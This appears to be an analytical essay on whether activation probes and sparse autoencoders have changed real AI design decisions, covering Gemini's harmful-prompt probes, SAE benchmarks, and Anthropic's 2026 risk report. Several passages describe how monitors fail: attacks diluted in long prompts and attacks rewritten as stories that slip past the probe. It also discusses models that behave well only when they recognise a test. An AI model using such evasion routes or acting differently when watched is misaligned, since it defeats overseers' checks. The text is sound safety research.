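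An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but a long prompt can still dilute the attack. If the probe gives each attack token 1,000 times the weight of any other token, the 100 attack tokens in the long prompt have a combined weight of 100,000, and the other 899,900 tokens have a combined weight of 899,900. The attack therefore has only about a tenth of the total weight, and the average is about 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 88 percent of long attacks.

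Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids this dilution but causes false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59 percent chance. One of the researchers' attention probes, scored by its highest-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of long harmless prompts.

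The probe that they selected for further tests combines the two methods. It calculates a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens,

average = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ its weight, and then takes the highest of these averages. In the example, a stray token that scores 9 among nine that score −1 gives an average of 0 if all ten have equal weight, so it does not raise an alarm. Ten attack tokens in a row give an average of 9, however long the rest of the prompt is. (The probe does this with ten separate sets of learned weights.)

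The table gives error rates in percent. "Rewritten attacks" are requests that a language model has disguised as part of a story.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, highest tokens | 0.0 | 44.0 | 3.9 | 21.93 |
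| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4 | 0.2 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The weighted error combines these tests with several others. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and operators want to avoid disrupting ordinary users. A false alarm on a harmless question about security counts least. The researchers used the same weights to set each probe's threshold, using prompts that were not in the final tests.

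The attention probe trained on long prompts had a slightly lower error than the selected probe, but its training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The redesign therefore saved money but did not achieve better accuracy than training on long prompts could. It also made trying many designs practical. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 designs and found one with an error of 2.53 percent.

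### Are the probes as good as a language model?

The last three rows of the table are language models that received a written instruction to classify each prompt. A caption in the paper describes the new probes as better than language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The table supports a more modest claim. The selected probe did better than Flash Lite and somewhat worse than Pro and Flash, and the paper's main text calls its best probes "comparable" to those two. (The printed weights and error rates give higher totals than the published ones, at 3.1 percent for Flash, 4.1 for Pro and 4.2 for the probe, but the same order.)

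The differences are also uncertain. On harmless conversations about security, the probe raised false alarms in 11.5 percent of cases and Flash in 19.7 percent. All the percentages for that test are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, in which case the probe would have raised seven false alarms and Flash twelve. Kramár and colleagues report wide error bars and overlapping intervals for most of their comparisons between methods.

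They are more confident that the new designs beat the old ones. They trained each design from 100 random seeds, kept the version that did best on validation data, and estimated by resampling how often one design would beat another. The selected probe beat each of four older designs in more than 99 percent of resamples, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51 percent. This procedure accounts for luck in training, but it does not account for the uncertainty that comes from small test sets, because it resamples the seeds and not the test prompts.

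Probes and language models also make different mistakes, so an operator can combine them. The selected probe missed 2.4 percent of attacks that used publicly known tricks to get past a model's safeguards, and Flash missed 8.7 percent. In conversations where the harmful purpose emerges over several turns, the probe missed 26.3 percent and Flash 13.5 percent. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest to the language model:

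- score at or below the lower threshold: treat the prompt as harmless
- score at or above the upper threshold: treat it as an attack
- score in between: ask Flash

The cascade did best when it sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash, with a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. If those prompts were of average length, the cascade would cost about 8 percent as much as running Flash on everything, and almost none of that cost would come from the probe. A setting that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone. The error bars are wide here too, and the researchers compared the settings on the test data, which may make the best one look slightly better than it is.

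None of these detectors is secure against an attacker who adapts to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the rewritten attacks by turning each request into a story, and another program checked that the answer to the story would still be harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5 percent of these attacks. If an attacker wrote five such stories, each with the same independent chance of success, at least one would get past the probe 94 percent of the time. Scoring prompts by their highest-scoring tokens lowered the miss rate to 3.9 percent but flagged nearly half of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

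These findings informed the probes that Google has since put into use with Gemini. By the standard for a design decision, this is a strong case, because readings from activations became part of a deployed system. The developers also compared their design with simpler probes, training that takes more compute, and language models, and tested it on several kinds of prompts that differed from the training data. They call the deployment successful but give no figures from it, such as how many attacks the probes have stopped or how many ordinary users they have interrupted. Google will also need to check the thresholds whenever it updates the model.

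The tests validate the probe as a detector but don't validate an explanation of how Gemini works. The selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short coding prompts but 6.7 percent of harmless questions about security, so it probably responds to a prompt's subject as well as its purpose. This is acceptable in a filter with known error rates, but it would be a serious flaw if the probe were used as evidence that Gemini represents malicious intent.

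### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

SAEs could in principle improve probes. If each latent stands for one concept, a classifier that uses a few relevant latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players' names from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them.

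Comparisons like this can easily favour the newer method. Suppose ten SAE probes and an ordinary probe all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each test score varies by about 0.01 by chance. The best of the ten SAE probes will typically score about 0.915, so a researcher who reports only that one will seem to have found an improvement.

To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated choosing a method before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because a method sometimes scores best on validation data by luck.

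They expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5 percent. SAE probes were then picked for up to 40 tasks, but performance still didn't improve meaningfully. With up to half the training labels flipped at random, an SAE probe had no advantage over ordinary logistic regression. When the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse.

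Reading the latents helped repair some of these probes. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The eight latents that best separated the classes included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On this task and one other, a probe that used only the top-ranked latent beat one that used all eight by 0.024 and 0.052 AUROC on the changed prompts. A third task seemed to need all eight. These gains are over the unpruned SAE probe, so they do not show that a pruned one would beat an ordinary probe.

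In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win and report that promising results repeatedly misled them at first. Each time they looked hard for a strong baseline, the SAEs' advantage disappeared.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), gave similar results for steering. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's task as answering a question such as "where should I visit today?" while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Fine-tuning and asking for the concept in the prompt both worked better than turning up an SAE latent. In a detection test with 500 concepts, four simple methods also beat the SAE.

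The steering result may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the latents. They used the latent that best predicted the concept's presence, but Guo and colleagues' work on Gemma suggests that such a latent is often a poor choice for an intervention. Peng and colleagues cite later research that found SAEs steer well with the right latents. Even so, when a sentence in the prompt is enough, another method needs substantial advantages to be worth using.

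### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Negative results also changed a research programme. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on trying to detect harmful requests with SAEs. They trained probes on data that included harmful requests with added text meant to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used other datasets and other ways of getting past safeguards, to check whether the probes generalised.

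Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. No single SAE latent could separate the two classes in the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on similar new prompts, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the changed prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on how many latents the probe could use. The probe still did significantly worse on the changed prompts than a linear probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the relevant information, and choosing better latents could not have recovered it.

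The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It cited this project, other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known defects of SAEs, such as latents that fail to fire on some examples of their concept. It still planned to use SAEs to explore unexpected behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues later cited the growing number of negative results as their reason for testing SAEs on planted features.

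Sam Marks, who led the auditing game on a model with a hidden objective, objected to judging SAEs by probing results. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent interpretable, might not give probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested whether a classifier should depend on only a few concepts, which is a claim about classifiers rather than about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that it would have been acceptable for SAEs to nearly match linear probes, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

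Marks makes a good point about the probes with few latents, but it does not explain the experiment on reconstructions, where the information itself was missing. Marks also holds that someone who uses a probe only as a classifier, without examining the direction it has learned, is not doing interpretability in the relevant sense. By that definition, the Gemini probes are a successful use of activations as data, but not a success in understanding a model.

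In the 2025 report, the DeepMind team was surprised by how well linear probes did and expected them to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. Several of the same people then worked on the Gemini probes and found that a simple linear probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt. The earlier tests had covered new tricks and new datasets, but not that change in prompt length.

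### Discovering concepts or acting on them

Peng and colleagues think researchers have been testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. The failures came from tasks in which someone names a concept in advance and then tries to detect, add or remove it. Other methods do this well, because a person who can name a concept can also collect examples of it or ask for it in a prompt. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because they supply a long list of candidates to search.

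The position paper's best evidence is a study that trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. The researchers picked out the latents that predicted how many readers responded to a headline, and a language model turned each latent into a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older ways of finding topics in text, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. All five people who wrote the position paper also worked on this study, so it is not independent support for the paper's view, but it includes the comparison with simpler methods that many SAE studies lack.

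Two other researchers used an SAE-based method to find differences between two language models. They found that the larger model was better at predicting old spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference few people would have thought to test for.

Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's study of how a model writes rhyming verse. The first line of the couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". This suggests that the model chooses the rhyme in advance, which the researchers supported by intervening on the latents. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the evidence comes from the interventions, not from a comparison with other methods of discovery.

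An imperfect tool may do better at discovery than at monitoring, partly because researchers can test its readings independently before making decisions. Suppose researchers use an SAE to generate 20 hypotheses about headlines, and 15 are wrong. They can test all 20 on new headlines, discard most of the wrong ones, and learn something from the rest. But if 15 of every 20 alarms from a monitor are false, somebody has to deal with every alarm for as long as the monitor runs.

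The distinction is less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on tasks that resemble discovery, such as noticing accidental patterns or wrong labels in a dataset, and got similar results with simpler methods. SAEs also gave little benefit in AuditBench's search for a hidden behaviour, another discovery task. However, Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which the target was known in advance and SAEs did better than baselines: they were used to stop a model from writing regular expressions when labelled examples were scarce.

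Marks expects only about 35 percent of interpretability's value to come from discovering unexpected problems. More would come from cases where people know what they want to control but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might say what it thinks is true or what it thinks people believe, and the two answers match whenever people are right. Ordinary labels cannot separate these two mechanisms, as Jayabahu's truth probes showed for a similar pair, but a researcher who could recognise them inside the model would not need the labels. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would come up often, since developers could put the same effort into creating better data.

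### Changes to data and models

Some readings have led people to change data or a model, though simpler methods could often have done the same. The DeepMind team found that some of its SAE probes relied on formatting. Harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources and differed in details such as whether they ended in a bracket, so a probe could score well without detecting harm. Because of this finding, the researchers rewrote the prompts in a uniform format, which changed the training data for all the probes.

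The team thinks it could have found the same flaw without SAEs, given more time. It also points out that the correction may have helped the competing linear probes, which might have learned to rely on the brackets if trained on the original data. The comparison between the two methods therefore understates what the SAE contributed. Researchers could measure that contribution by training linear probes on the data before and after the correction and comparing them on the changed prompts.

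A second change was to a profession classifier that relied on gender, like the one in the SCR benchmark. Using a method called SHIFT, Marks and colleagues removed the latents they judged to be about gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. The edit worked, but other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the texts also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. The argument for SHIFT still applies to cues that have no obvious words to delete, but there is no evidence that it works on them.

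Simple methods have matched interpretability tools elsewhere too. In the auditing game, where several teams examined SAE latents, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

Other findings are diagnoses. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2024 study that used SAEs to identify undesirable features in a preference model, a kind of reward model. The rabbit example is also a diagnosis, since it describes how a finished model writes a poem. Such work can suggest what to change, but it would count as a design decision only if a developer retrained the model in light of the finding, also tried a simpler correction, and measured which worked better.

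### Internal evidence in a risk report

Companies also make decisions about whether a model is safe enough to use, and a reading of its activations could affect those. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out an argument about the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. One of its claims is that severe misalignment which runs through a model's behaviour and has escaped notice is very unlikely. Four lines of argument support this claim:

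- experience with the company's earlier models
- experience with training deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour
- the particular way in which the company trained these models
- an alignment assessment, which examines the models themselves

Evidence from activations would bear most directly on the assessment. How much it should count depends on how often the tool would find a problem that exists. Suppose the chance that a model is misaligned is p, the tool detects misalignment with probability d, and it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance becomes

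p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 5 percent and d at 90 percent, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. But in the Lottery study, investigators using an activation oracle identified the quirk in only 16 percent of attempts on the distilled models. With d at 16 percent, a clean result lowers the chance from 5 percent to 4.2 percent, which would hardly affect a decision to release a model. The right value of d for a commercial model is unknown.

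The four lines of argument may also fail together. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the alignment assessment could miss a problem, and so could the assessments of earlier models that inform the company's experience. An internal reading could help because it does not rely on the model's outward behaviour. A probe that detects when a model recognises a test, like the one Anthropic used on Claude Mythos, could correct for the problem if its error rates were known.

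METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or how well it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

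The reviewers' agreement was therefore not based mainly on evidence about the models' goals, whether from their behaviour or their activations. An argument based on the models' limited abilities weakens as models improve, so later reports will have to rely more on evidence about goals.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or repeat any measurements. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. To judge a probe's reading, a reviewer would need more access, including the examples used to calibrate the probe and its results on models with a known fault.
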